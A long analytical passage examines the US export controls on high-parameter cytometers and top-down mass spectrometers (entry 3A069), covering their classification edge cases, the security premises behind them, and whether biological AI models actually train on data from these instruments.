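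There is a reasonable case for controlling the general-purpose spectrometer. Its makers developed its high resolution, which it needs to analyze large proteins in detail. BIS also says a property can meet the test even if other products share it. The garage door opener is only a partial analogy, because it would do the controlled job badly, while the spectrometer may do top-down work very well.

The case against control is stronger. The same resolution is also useful for peptides and other small molecules, so it isn't specific to whole proteins. BIS also uses broader wording when it wants to control every instrument that can do a job. Entry 3A233, in the eCFR's text of the control list, covers certain mass spectrometers "capable of" measuring ions above a given mass. In 3A069, BIS instead used "specially designed", called the new controls narrowly focused, and left other mass spectrometers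 in 3A999. A general-purpose instrument most likely stays in 3A999 too.

Whether an instrument is controlled could depend on the options a buyer orders. A manufacturer might add an operating mode for intact proteins, or hardware to break up very large ions. These features are more closely connected to top-down proteomics, though some of this hardware also helps with peptides. The law firm Steptoe notes that it is often unclear which properties make a product meet an entry's criteria. An exporter in doubt can ask BIS for a formal classification.

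If this narrow reading is right, paragraph .b may cover few instruments. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to sell one machine for many kinds of analysis, so a laboratory could do top-down work on a spectrometer that the entry does not cover. A broad reading would cover many more machines, but it would be hard to reconcile with BIS's description of the rule as narrow.

### Hard cases among cytometers

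A conventional cytometer with 25 detectors in total falls just outside paragraph .a. Manufacturers often advertise the number of colors, which leaves out the detectors for scattered light. BIS did not limit the threshold to fluorescence detectors, so the entry's plain wording covers a machine with 24 fluorescence detectors and two scatter detectors, which has 26 in total.

The count could be larger still, depending on how "channels" is read. Cytometry software can record the height, area and width of each pulse separately. If each of these counted as a channel, a machine with nine detectors would have 27, and the entry would cover many ordinary machines. BIS probably did not intend this, since it calls the controlled instruments "high-parameter", but it did not rule out this reading.

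The detector count does not matter for a small spectral machine such as Cytek's Northern Lights. It is the smaller of the company's two main spectral lines and comes with one to three lasers. Cytek has registered a clinical version as a medical device in China and the European Union, but neither registration removes the instrument from 3A069, because BIS's medical exclusion depends on the FDA. In its annual report, Cytek said only that it planned to seek US clinical approvals for certain products.

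It is less clear what counts as "spectral analysis". Cytek describes its ImageStream, which photographs cells as they flow past, as "multispectral", but the machine has up to 12 image channels, far below the threshold, and separates the colors by compensation. According to the 2025 review *Flow Cytometry*, some vendors say their software unmixes data when it performs compensation, so an exporter cannot safely rely on the label. Under the "specially designed" test, the better evidence is what the developers built the instrument to do, such as record each dye's whole spectrum. By the same reasoning, new unmixing software would probably not bring an older 20-detector conventional machine into the entry.

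A laboratory can bring its 25-detector machine up to the threshold by adding another detector, which 3A069 does not cover by itself. A later sale or transfer of the machine would then involve a controlled instrument. A manufacturer that planned from the start to ship the machine and the extra detector separately would be taking a risk, because BIS might treat the two shipments as an attempt to evade the control. Instructions for the upgrade could also count as production technology under 3E069, since production includes assembly.

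BIS may have covered small spectral machines because buyers can upgrade them. Cytek says customers can add lasers to its spectral analyzers to measure more markers. If BIS had applied the threshold of 26 to spectral machines too, a buyer might have ordered a small one and upgraded it later. BIS did not give this reason, but it would justify covering spectral machines of every size.

A mass cytometer is harder to classify. Researchers label the antibodies with metals instead of dyes, and the instrument vaporizes each cell in a plasma (a hot, electrically charged gas) and counts the metal ions by mass. It may have a single ion detector but dozens of mass channels, so it would meet the threshold, which is worded in terms of "channels". To be covered, it must also be a "flow cytometer", which BIS describes in the preamble as an instrument that measures several characteristics of individual cells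 or particles simultaneously. A mass cytometer fits that description, although its detector does not measure light.

The exporter would also have to check entry 3A233, which BIS controls for nuclear nonproliferation reasons. It covers plasma mass spectrometers that can measure ions of 230 atomic mass units or more at a specified resolution. The metals in common antibody labels are lighter than that, but the entry depends on what the instrument can measure, so the exporter needs to know the instrument's full mass range. A mass cytometer would not fall under paragraph .b of 3A069 unless it also had liquid chromatography and was specially designed for whole proteins.

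### Why 26?

BIS does not say in the rule or its announcement why it chose the number 26. The number could be meant to measure data quality or to separate expensive research machines from routine ones.

The detector count has some basis as a measure of quality for conventional cytometers, because each dye needs its own detector and the count therefore limits how many markers the machine can measure on one cell. But it doesn't measure how sensitive the detectors are, how well the dyes work together or how carefully the laboratory prepares its samples, so a well-run 20-color experiment could produce better data than a poor one with 30 colors.

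The connection is weaker for spectral machines. Mage and colleagues write that reagents and the number of detectors used to limit the size of a panel, the set of dyes used together, but that noise from unmixing is now the practical limit. In their 70-dye test, the instrument had more detectors than dyes, but the results were still unusable.

The number is also not the technical limit. Researchers measured spectra with 32 detector channels in 2012, according to *Using Spectral Flow Cytometry for CAR T-Cell Clinical Trials*, and others have since published a 50-color panel.

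A division of the market is the more plausible explanation, though the evidence is thin. In Cytek's range, for example, the Guava easyCyte, a conventional machine for entry-level and mid-range users, measures up to 14 parameters, and the larger research analyzers are spectral. The number 26 makes no difference to either group. It matters for large conventional machines, where it may have been a convenient way to include the top models and leave out the rest. Exporters can at least check a detector count easily, which they can't do with a measure such as noise after unmixing.

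Even for those machines, the threshold does not limit the total amount of data. A cytometer that records 25 values for each of 10,000 cells a second produces 900 million values an hour. It would reach the 1.44 billion values in the earlier example after 96 minutes.

But it could not measure 40 markers on the same cell. A researcher could divide the markers among several tubes, but would then have to infer how markers from different tubes occur together. Mage and colleagues say that a single large panel can reveal unexpected combinations that separate panels would miss, and that a large panel helps when a sample is small, as with blood from children. If the controlled cytometers are distinctively valuable for AI training, the reason is more likely to be these joint measurements than the volume of data.

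## The security argument and its premises

Even if large panels make the controlled cytometers unusually good at producing data for AI, US security suffers only if a hostile state would put that data to military use and would struggle to get it without American machines. BIS never set out its reasoning step by step, but the preamble and the announcement imply five premises:

1. Certain states seek military advantage from biotechnology combined with AI.
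2. Large, high-quality biological datasets help to train the AI they would use.
3. The controlled instruments are an important source of such data.
4. Withholding American instruments reduces the data those states obtain.
5. The gain in security outweighs the cost.

Premises 2 to 4 are matters of degree, and their effects multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that a military program gets a tenth of its useful training data from these instruments and the rule cuts that supply by 30 percent. The program would lose 3 percent of its useful training data. A control can therefore work as intended at each step and still achieve little overall.

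BIS also has an argument that does not depend on AI. It wrote that the instruments can serve research of concern to US security, "including" by generating datasets, which allows for more direct uses. A military laboratory could test how a drug affects soldiers' blood cells and act on the results without training a model. This argument does not need premise 2, and premise 3 becomes a claim about the instruments' value to the research itself. Evidence that AI developers can do without cytometry data would therefore weaken BIS's case but not refute it.

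### What BIS supports and what it asserts

BIS cites outside sources only for the general danger that premise 1 describes. One is Executive Order 14081, which President Biden issued in September 2022 to promote the US biotechnology industry. As BIS summarizes it, the order describes biotechnology as promising but inherently dual-use, and calls for protecting the United States from adversaries that could acquire threatening technologies and data. As a statement of US policy, the order explains why the administration worried about foreign access to biological data, but it isn't evidence that any state has a military program.

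The other source is the annual threat assessment that the U.S. Intelligence Community (2024) published in February 2024. BIS quotes it as warning that AI and biotechnology are proliferating "at a [challenging] rate". The bracketed edit changes the subject, because in the original the rate "makes it challenging for companies and governments to shape norms" on civil liberties, privacy and ethics. BIS then quotes a warning that converging technologies could lead to "asymmetric threats", meaning ways for a weaker force to offset a stronger one, but replaces the agencies' example, advanced drones, with an ellipsis.

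BIS could have cited stronger passages from the same assessment. The agencies wrote that China wants technological superiority for economic, political and military gain, and they listed biotechnology among its priorities. They also judged that China "probably" has capabilities relevant to chemical and biological warfare. But their examples of the Chinese military's AI research were missile guidance, target detection and autonomous systems, and they foresaw China using its large store of genetic data for precision medicine and agriculture.

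BIS's wording of premise 1 also varies. In the announcement, it wrote that "evidence suggests" certain countries are pursuing military advantage from these techniques, but cited no evidence. In the rule a day later, it stated the same claim as fact. It did not name the countries in either document, but news reports did. VOA, for example, wrote that the department had warned about China. The licensing policy makes China an obvious candidate, but a claim about "certain countries" is harder to check than a claim about a named country.

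BIS supports premises 2 and 3 only by describing the instruments as sources of large datasets suitable for developing AI. Cytometers do produce a lot of data, but BIS would also need to show that developers rely on this kind of data, and it names no model trained on it.

BIS gives no argument for premise 4, and it does not discuss foreign manufacturers or the instruments that Chinese laboratories already own. On premise 5, it calls the controls "calibrated" and "narrowly focused", but the only cost it estimates is the paperwork. The US-China Business Council, a trade group for American companies in China, disputed premise 5 in its *USCBC Comment on Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025), arguing that the instruments' end uses are overwhelmingly civilian and that BIS had not consulted industry.

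BIS may hold classified evidence for some of these premises, as agencies often do in export-control matters. But outsiders can't give weight to evidence they haven't seen, and the published support for the premises after the first is thin.

### Public evidence on state military biotechnology

The most specific official allegation came in December 2021, when BIS put China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its research institutes on the Entity List. According to a law-firm overview on Mondaq, BIS said that they used biotechnology to support the Chinese military, "to include purported brain-control weaponry". The word "purported" leaves open whether such a weapon existed or could work. BIS did not mention this allegation in the January 2025 rule.

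The fullest public account of the threat is *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), which the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) published three months after the rule. Congress created the commission in 2022. Its members and staff consulted more than 1,800 people and reviewed both classified and public material. They concluded that China is investing heavily in gene editing, human-machine teaming and other biotechnologies and aiming them at military applications.

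Much of their argument rests on military-civil fusion, China's policy of removing barriers between civilian and defense research. If the army has access to a civilian laboratory's results, the laboratory's purchases can have military value even when it is honest about its plans. This is the best reason for a control that covers a whole country. It also makes premise 1 hard to disprove, because any advanced biology in China could then count as potentially military.

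NSCEB's most dramatic warning is that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), could one day have "genetically enhanced PLA super-soldiers with fused human and artificial intelligence." Its evidence includes the Communist Party's long-standing calls for "population improvement," the party's support for research on the genetic basis of intelligence, and the Chinese scientist who produced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. China imprisoned that scientist, which makes him a poor example of a state program, although NSCEB calls him only "ostensibly" rogue and notes that he soon returned to the laboratory.

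Breaking Defense (2025), a military news outlet, described the super-soldiers as "at the very edge of plausibility". Michelle Rozo, the commission's vice-chair, told the outlet, "This isn't science fiction."

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, welcomed the instrument controls five days after they took effect. In FDD's *New U.S. Export Controls Seek to Prevent China From Weaponizing Biotech* (2025), Jack Burnham and Johanna Yang cite China's leading military textbook, which treats biology as a domain of "military struggle" and discusses using biological tools to improve soldiers' performance. They also describe extensive ties between the PLA and the Chinese companies BGI and MGI Tech. The textbook is good evidence of military interest in biology but weaker evidence of a working program, because armies write about many technologies that they never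 field.

A later official statement adds little on military use. In June 2026, NSCEB announced an analysis of how China was advancing its biotechnology sector through national strategy, regulation, infrastructure, investment and data (NSCEB 2026). The announcement supports the view that Beijing regards biological data as important, but a government would take the same measures to develop medicine and exports.

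This evidence makes a convincing case that China's military is interested in biotechnology and that the state has given itself ways to draw on civilian work. The rule needs a stronger version of premise 1, in which a military program trains AI on detailed measurements of cells or whole proteins, and there is much less public evidence for that.

Most of the public evidence also concerns genetic data. BGI is one of the world's largest genome research organizations, and MGI is known for its DNA sequencers. NSCEB's clearest example of the Chinese state misusing biological data is a case of domestic repression, the collection of genomic data from millions of people in Xinjiang to identify Uyghurs. Entry 3A069 does not cover sequencers, the instruments that most of these examples involve.

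### China's response

The Chinese government has rejected the broader accusation, though the statements cited here concern other US measures. A week before the rule, US lawmakers urged the Commerce Department to consider restricting biotechnology exports to the Chinese military. The news report *US imposing new export controls on biotech equipment over China concerns* quotes the Chinese Embassy in Washington expressing general opposition, apparently in response to the lawmakers.

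On January 8, 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce objected to the Pentagon's list of Chinese "military companies". China Daily's *China opposes US listing certain Chinese firms as 'military companies'* (2025) reports that the ministry accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security and making "groundless accusations" against China's military-civilian integration strategy. The ministry disputed the US account of the strategy but did not deny that China has one.

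The ministry went further in September 2025, after BIS added more Chinese entities to the Entity List. It said Washington was using national security as a pretext to curb China's biotechnology, semiconductor, aerospace and logistics industries, according to MLex's *China opposes new US export controls, questions timing before trade talks* (2025). This charge is easier to make because NSCEB's members openly want to "slow China down" in a commercial race as well as a military one. But a government can have both motives, so evidence of commercial rivalry does not show that the military concern is invented.

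### Four military uses

BIS gives four examples of military applications that AI trained on the data could support: human performance enhancement, brain-machine interfaces, biologically inspired synthetic materials, and "possibly biological weapons". It names only enhancement and materials when describing what certain countries are already pursuing. The four applications differ considerably in how much they depend on measuring cells or proteins.

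**Human performance enhancement** has the closest connection, at least in its modest forms. An air force might want to predict which pilots recover quickly from lost sleep. Researchers could take blood before and after a sleepless night, use a cytometer to record changes in immune cells, and use a mass spectrometer to identify altered proteins. A model could then search for patterns that predict recovery, but it would also need a measure of recovery that a cytometer can't provide, such as reaction times. The number of willing pilots would limit the size of the dataset long before the speed of the machine did.

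Research of this sort is ordinary military medicine. NSCEB reports that the US Air Force is studying gut microbes for signs of stress or fatigue, aiming to develop probiotics that keep personnel alert. China's military probably has similar interests. A developer of genetic enhancements, by contrast, would first need DNA from many people and records of their traits to learn which variants affect endurance or intelligence. Cytometers could not supply that dataset, though they might help to check edited cells later.

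**Brain-machine interfaces** depend mainly on electrical signals. An interface that lets a person steer a drone must detect the activity of living brain cells in real time and convert it into commands. A flow cytometer needs loose cells in a liquid, so researchers must first break up the tissue, which destroys the connections between the cells and the timing of their signals. Cytometry and protein analysis can help show how the body reacts to an implant, which affects how long the implant keeps working. But a control aimed at this use would start with neural recording equipment, such as that made by the US company Plexon.

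**Biologically inspired materials** include fibers that imitate spider silk. NSCEB describes US manufacturers developing these fibers, with Defense Department support, for lighter and stronger uniforms. A mass spectrometer can check whether engineered microbes have made the intended protein, and a cell sorter can pick out the microbes that produce the most. But to design a better fiber, a model would need to link protein sequences to strength and stretch, which are measured with mechanical tests.

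The rule's thresholds also fit this use poorly. A sorter can often pick out productive microbes with one or two fluorescent signals, so a laboratory would not need 26 detectors. Natural silk proteins are very large, and top-down analysis works best on small proteins.

**Biological weapons** are the gravest use on the list, and the word "possibly" suggests that BIS was least sure of this one. The concern about states is real. NSCEB cites State Department findings that Russia and North Korea maintain offensive biological weapons programs and that some of China's dual-use research may breach the treaty banning such weapons. But the controlled instruments serve general biology, and the knowledge they produce about cells and proteins also goes into vaccines and treatments. BIS did not explain how this knowledge would advance a weapon.

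The legal design of the controls suggests that weapons were a secondary concern. The EAR list chemical and biological weapons as a separate reason for control, with its own country group, D:3, but BIS used neither in the new entries. Most chemical and biological weapons controls are harmonized through the Australia Group, a 42-member association that monitors trade in weapons-related goods, but BIS imposed the instrument controls on its own authority.

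### Slowing a state and stopping a small group

BIS wrote that biotechnology combined with AI could strengthen the militaries of countries of concern and "lower barriers" to designing and using novel weapons. These are separate dangers because they involve different people. A military already has laboratories, money and trained staff, and wants to do more. Lower barriers matter most to those with few of these resources, such as a terrorist cell or a lone attacker.

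The U.S. Intelligence Community judged in 2024 that terrorists would remain interested in chemical, biological and radioactive attacks. It said they were circulating instructions, of varied credibility, for making toxic or radioactive weapons from "widely available materials". People working that way have little reason to buy a high-parameter cytometer, fill a database and train a model. If they used biological AI at all, it would more likely be a model someone else had already trained.

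The rule would do little to stop small groups from buying the instrument, because it works mainly by destination and a small group can operate anywhere. 3A069 would not stop a private group in Munich or Boston from buying one, but it would probably stop a cancer hospital in Shanghai.

The controls make more sense if their target is a state. BIS cannot readily tell which Chinese hospital shares its data with the military, so it restricts them all. Its case-by-case test of "military potential" also concerns countries. Even the presumption of denial for Group E is aimed at governments and does not cover terrorists in Germany or Brazil.

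The rule might also hinder small groups indirectly. If a state used data from the instruments to build a dangerous model and then released the model publicly, anyone could download it. Denying the state that data might prevent this. But this benefit depends on the same premises about data and supply, and it also assumes that the state would give away a model with military value. NSCEB addresses non-state actors more directly by calling for defensive technologies, including systems to detect biological threats early.

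Even against a state, the rule adds less than it first appears, because the Academy of Military Medical Sciences has needed a license for every item under the EAR, including any American cytometer, since December 2021. The new controls mainly affect buyers that BIS had not already listed. Most of these are presumably civilian, so the benefit depends on how many would resell their machines or pass on their data. NSCEB warns that buyers can hide the intended use or divert goods to someone else, and that controls on particular users are already being circumvented.

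NSCEB recommended that the Commerce Department consider blocking sales of specific, highly sophisticated biotechnology items to all of China. But it expected such controls to delay China for less time than semiconductor controls, because much of biotechnology's value lies in people, data and industrial processes that export controls can't easily contain. It also wanted the government to remove controls once they stopped working. BIS did not say how long a delay it expected from the instrument rule, and it set no date to check whether the rule had caused one.

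## Whether biological AI depends on data from these instruments

Developers of biological AI models usually describe their training data, so outsiders can check premises 2 and 3. Most of the training data for the best-known models comes from DNA sequencers, which the rule does not cover. The few models trained on cytometry data are recent and small, and their measured gains are modest.

### What the leading models learned from

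Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, is the best documented case. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe its training dataset, OpenGenome2, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. The dataset contains 8.84 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA and RNA. About 79 percent of them come from 15,032 genomes of eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as plants, animals and fungi. Another 854 billion come from metagenomes, which researchers obtain by sequencing all the DNA in a sample of material such as seawater or gut contents. Bacteria and archaea supply 357 billion more. The larger version of the model has 40 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, so some of the data must have been used more than once.

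The developers took most of this material from public databases. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), the version published in Nature, the dataset they compiled, the code and the trained model are all open. A laboratory in Shanghai can download the dataset without owning any instrument.

Models that learn only from sequences can already help design working viruses. In August 2026, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported using Evo 1 and Evo 2, which were trained on genomes, to design complete bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). They synthesized nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 of them, or about 5 percent, worked (Ozkan 2026, *Scientists use AI to design new viruses for the first time*).

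Protein models also depend on sequencers, though less obviously. Biologists rarely read a protein's sequence directly. They sequence its gene and translate it, since each group of three DNA letters specifies one amino acid, the building block of proteins. A comparison by Brixi and colleagues lists ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, as having 98 billion parameters and learning from 771 billion tokens, the small units into which a model divides its data. ESM3 learned from protein structures and descriptions of what proteins do, as well as from sequences.

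AlphaFold 3 was trained mainly on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures. Researchers determine these structures with X-rays, electron microscopes or nuclear magnetic resonance, which locates atoms by their response to magnetic fields. A mass spectrometer can confirm which protein a sample contains but does not record the position of every atom.

Cytometry data would be most likely to appear in cell models. Google DeepMind announced one of the newest, AlphaGenome 2, on November 11, 2026 (Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues, *AlphaGenome 2*). The model takes a stretch of a million DNA letters and a type of cell, and predicts which genes that cell will use. Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues trained it on atlases of single human and mouse cells and on measurements from whole tissues (*AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*). The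 data included more than 107 million single-cell profiles from 68 types of tissue, according to a Bulgarian news report, Dir.bg's *Google научи изкуствен интелект да предсказва как ДНК управлява различните клетки*.

Most of the cell profiles in such atlases come from single-cell RNA sequencing. A laboratory breaks each cell open and attaches a DNA barcode to its RNA, the working copies of its active genes. It then sequences the RNA from all the cells together and uses the barcodes to match the RNA to its cell. The result is a table like a cytometer's, with one row per cell, but it has thousands of columns, one per gene, and many of the entries are zero.

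Smaller groups use the same kind of data. *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) describes a model trained on 234 human datasets from a public portal run by the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organization. The developers kept only cells prepared on one company's sequencing platform and removed cancer cells and poor-quality cells, leaving about 27.5 million. Training took about 30 hours on six advanced chips. The Arc Institute trained its State model partly on Tahoe-100M, a public dataset of about 100 million cancer cells exposed to many different drugs. The dataset's makers also used sequencing to measure the cells.

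| Model | Main training data | Reported size | Instruments behind the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evo 2 | DNA and RNA sequences | 8.84 trillion nucleotides | DNA sequencers |
| ESM3 | Protein sequences, structures and functions | 771 billion tokens | Mainly DNA sequencers |
| AlphaFold 3 | Molecular structures | Most of a public archive | X-ray equipment, electron microscopes, magnetic resonance |
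| AlphaGenome 2 | Gene activity and other signs of how cells use DNA | Over 107 million cell profiles, plus tissue data | DNA sequencers |
| State | Gene activity, partly after drug treatment | About 100 million cells in Tahoe-100M alone | DNA sequencers |

None of these models needed a high-parameter cytometer or a top-down spectrometer as its main source of data. A cytometer may have sorted some of the cells first, because laboratories often use one to pick out rare or living cells before sequencing them, but such sorting usually requires only a few colors.

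Premise 3 therefore does not accurately describe the leading models. But BIS claimed only that the instruments produce data suitable for developing AI, which could be true even if few developers use the data yet. The better question is whether cytometry and whole-protein data could add information that sequences can't.

### Measuring what a protein does

The strongest argument for BIS is that sequence data leaves out properties that protein designers want to improve. A genome shows which sequences survived evolution, but not how tightly a protein binds its target or how much of it a cell makes. To improve one of those properties, a designer needs measurements of it, preferably for thousands of variants, and a cell sorter combined with a sequencer can supply them.

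Suppose a company wants an antibody drug that binds a tumor protein more tightly. The antibody's binding region has about 120 amino acids, and each can be replaced by any of 19 others, so there are 120 × 19 = 2,280 variants with a single change. The company puts one variant on the surface of each yeast cell and adds the tumor protein, labeled with a dye. Cells that bind the protein more tightly glow more brightly. The sorter divides the cells into four tubes by brightness, and the sequencer counts how often each variant appears in each tube.

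If 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the cells with one variant land in tubes 1 to 4, that variant's average score is:

0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.0

A variant that lands mostly in tube 1 would score close to 1. Repeating the calculation for all 2,280 variants gives a model a measured effect for each one, which no genome database contains.

Biologists call this kind of experiment deep mutational scanning. Brixi and colleagues used results from many such scans to test Evo 2, but not to train it. For a wide range of bacterial and human proteins, the model gave lower probabilities to mutations that laboratories had found to be harmful. It did this about as well as leading protein models of a similar design. The model had evidently learned a good deal about function from sequence data alone.

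But they also wrote that training with experimental feedback may be needed to improve the quality of what Evo 2 generates. If they are right, sequence data will become relatively less important and instruments that measure function will become more valuable as developers move from predicting the effects of natural mutations to designing new functions. BIS could reasonably want to act before that happens.

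The experiment above, however, needs only two colors, one for the tumor protein and one to check how much antibody each yeast cell displays. A conventional sorter with ten detectors would be enough, and 3A069 does not cover it. Many other scans need no sorter. If a mutation determines whether a cell lives or dies, researchers can sequence the survivors. The best argument for the value of sorting therefore supports controlling ordinary sorters, which BIS chose not to do.

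### Models trained on cytometry data

Models trained on cytometry data provide a more direct argument for the rule. Several groups have built them since 2024, mostly by adapting a method from language models. They hide some of each cell's measurements and train the model to fill them in from the rest. A model that has learned how the markers vary together can then help with tasks that have few labeled examples, such as recognizing a disease.

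*CytoBERT* (Qadri, Hiller and colleagues, 2026) trained such a model on about 50 million human cells from 15 studies, using only data from ImmPort, a public archive of immunology research. The studies used mass cytometers, whose status under 3A069 is uncertain. Together, the studies covered 220 markers, although a single study usually measures between 5 and 50. The model had to predict a quarter of each cell's nonzero values, each to the nearest of ten levels.

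The researchers then trained CytoBERT further to classify samples from seven studies, on conditions including HIV, peanut allergy and severe COVID-19. They compared it with an identical model that had skipped the first stage of training, with an established neural network, and with logistic regression, a simple statistical method that used only the average value of each marker. CytoBERT had the best average rank of the four, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.093). Differences at least this large would appear about 9 times in 100 if the four methods were equally good.

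This is weak support for premise 2. The gains were clearest on two studies that the model had not seen in its first stage of training, which is where broad training should help. Yet training on data from 50 million cells did not give the model a reliable advantage over logistic regression.

The small number of people may explain why. The seven studies used for testing had 396 subjects in total, and one had only 20. Scores rose substantially when samples from the same person appeared in both the training and the test data, probably because the models had learned to recognize individuals instead of diseases. Measuring more cells from the same people would not solve that problem.

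The evidence for flow cytometry is a little stronger. In *Towards a Cytometry Foundation Model*, Zhuang, Mashford and colleagues (2026) used 14,014 mouse samples measured at an Australian facility between 1995 and 2015. They trained a model, GPCT, to predict a mouse's sex from its immune cells, which differ between the sexes too subtly for an expert to see easily on a plot. They scored the model by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen pair of mice, one of each sex, in the right order. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

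GPCT scored 0.938 with a first stage of training on unlabeled cells, while a simpler version without that stage scored 0.906. In a harder test, the task was to identify which of five genes was missing from each of 72 mice. The best version, first trained on data from 6,904 other mice, was right 74 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing among five equally common genes. A version trained only on the smaller dataset did almost as well. But with just one labeled mouse per gene, the version with the extra training matched the other version's best result with up to eight.

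So cytometry data can help train AI, as BIS assumed. But most of these experiments used only eight colors, and the panels for the mice with missing genes had ten markers. Neither needs an instrument with 26 detectors, so a laboratory could have produced the same data on machines that BIS left uncontrolled. The clearest evidence for premise 2 therefore counts against premise 3.

Two other models leave the same gap. *Cytometry masked autoencoder* describes cyMAE, a 2024 model that identified cell types accurately and improved predictions about the people who gave the samples. According to Qadri and colleagues, it works only with one fixed panel of 30 markers. They also describe ImmuneFM, a 2025 model that accepts different panels but whose developers have not released a working version. Thirty markers is closer to what BIS had in mind, but cyMAE was built for mass cytometry, so it provides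 little evidence about spectral machines.

The closest match to BIS's theory is a commercial partnership between IMU Biosciences, which uses AI to profile the immune system, and the instrument maker Waters, reported in Technology Networks' *IMU Waters partner to advance AI immune profiling*. IMU will use the BD FACSDiscover line, which includes spectral machines of the kind that 3A069 covers. The announcement shows that at least one developer considers such data worth paying for. However, it reports no measured benefit to a model, and the deal also includes equipment for single-cell sequencing.

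### What happens when developers change the data

The models above show which data developers chose to use. BIS needs to know how much worse a model becomes when its developer has to do without some of that data, and experiments that vary the data come closer to measuring this.

Zhuang and colleagues tested how well GPCT, after different kinds of training, could predict the sex of mice measured with each of the two most common panels in their mouse data. Each panel has eight markers. Seven are the same in both, and the eighth is the protein KLRG1 in one and CD25 in the other.

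| Data used for training | AUC on the KLRG1 panel | AUC on the CD25 panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other panels only | 0.878 | 0.904 |
| The same panel only | 0.920 | 0.934 |
| All panels | 0.938 | 0.953 |

For the KLRG1 panel, the first two rows use similar amounts of data. About 7,000 mice had been measured with other panels, and about 6,000 measured with the KLRG1 panel were available for training in each round. The smaller set gave the better model. Combining the two sets roughly doubled the data and raised the score by another 0.018. Matching the data to the task therefore mattered more here than quantity, even though most of the other data came from panels that differed by a single marker. Changes in equipment or reagents over the years may account for part of the gap.

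This matters for the rule because a government, unlike the builders of public archives, could order every military hospital to use the same panel, reagents and settings. If it collected blood from 100,000 soldiers and measured 40 markers on a million cells from each, one machine running continuously at 10,000 cells a second would take about 116 days. The data would be far more uniform than that from the 15 studies behind CytoBERT, and no equivalent would be publicly available.

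That is probably the most plausible dataset the rule could prevent. But the same arithmetic suggests that a program would need only a few machines, even allowing for cleaning, breakdowns and idle nights. Collecting and staining 100,000 samples would be the larger task. It is also unclear whether 40 markers would make a much better model than 25. A researcher could test this at little expense by training the same model twice on an existing 40-marker dataset, once with all the markers and once with 15 removed. Neither Qadri and colleagues nor Zhuang and colleagues report such a test, and BIS did not cite one.

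Brixi and colleagues deliberately left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, out of Evo 2's training data as a safety measure. In one of two checks on the effect, they measured perplexity, which indicates how uncertain a model is about the next DNA letter. A model that always gives the correct letter a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that guesses evenly among the four letters has a perplexity of 4. Evo 2's perplexity was high on the excluded kinds of virus, so it predicted their sequences poorly.

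Second, they compared its predictions with laboratory measurements of mutations in proteins. The predictions correlated with the measurements for bacterial and human proteins, but not for proteins from viruses that infect humans. The researchers concluded that the exclusion had worked as intended.

Viral proteins may be harder to predict for other reasons, so a cleaner test would train two otherwise identical models, one with the viral genomes and one without. Even so, the result supports the general form of premise 2, because training on trillions of letters of other DNA did not make up for the missing viral genomes. Developers of other models have made different choices about viral data. *ViroBench* (2026), a set of tests for DNA models, groups the models by whether their training data covered many viruses, only phages or none.

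The experiment is limited evidence about the instrument rule, because the missing data were sequences and the developers chose to leave them out. An export control has to work on a developer who wants the data and will look for another source. The experiment also suggests that missing data harm a model most when nothing else in the training data resembles them. For cytometry, the harm would depend on how much of the same information a developer can get from RNA measurements, other antibody methods or smaller panels.

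Other findings also suggest that data in general matters to biological AI. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* describes EDEN, a family of DNA models with up to 28 billion parameters, trained on 9.7 trillion letters of DNA from microbes. Its developers concluded that the quality and diversity of the data mattered as much as the size of the model. *Computational blueprints for cell fate programming*, a 2026 review, says that cell models are limited partly by a shortage of large experiments that disturb cells and record the response, and by a bias toward well-studied tissues.

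These limits have more to do with how experiments are designed than with which detector they use. To learn how cells respond to a drug, a developer has to treat cells with it. Either a cytometer or a sequencer can record the response, and Tahoe-100M used sequencing.

AlphaGenome 2 also improved with newer training data. It found twice as many of the DNA variants known to alter gene activity in particular cells as its predecessor and more specialized models did, at a setting where 90 percent of its positive calls were correct. Its developers changed the model's design at the same time, so the result does not show how much the single-cell atlases contributed.

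### Whole proteins and fragments

Less evidence is available for the mass spectrometers. *Multimodal landscape of atherosclerotic plaques*, a review of mass spectrometry imaging, mentions two kinds of AI models for proteomics. One predicts the properties of peptides, the protein fragments that bottom-up methods measure. The other learns by filling in hidden peaks in a spectrum, much as CytoBERT fills in hidden markers. The review gives no dataset sizes or measured gains for either.

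Peptide models learn from bottom-up data, which many uncontrolled spectrometers can produce. Laboratories have been depositing this data in public archives for years. No model trained on top-down data is as prominent, and collecting top-down data on the same scale would take longer because each run usually identifies fewer proteins.

The argument for controlling top-down instruments is that their data would be hard to replace. Peptide data would not show which modifications occurred together on the same copy of a protein, and a developer would need that information to predict how combinations of modifications change the protein's behavior. A model that made such predictions might help explain how cells pass signals or respond to stress, and stress is relevant to human performance.

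But that model is hypothetical. Premise 3 holds today only if developers are using whole-protein data at scale, and there is little public sign that they are. It could hold later, but someone would first have to show that knowing the combinations improves a model's predictions enough to matter. The control on spectrometers is better understood as a precaution against future uses than as a response to how anyone trains AI now.

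### Other ways to measure the same cells

A developer who wants data on many proteins in single cells has alternatives to a high-parameter flow cytometer. The closest is CITE-seq, in which researchers label antibodies with short DNA tags instead of dyes, and a sequencer counts the tags. Signals from the tags do not overlap the way signals from dyes do, so a panel can include more than 100 proteins. The same run also measures each cell's RNA, which a flow cytometer does not.

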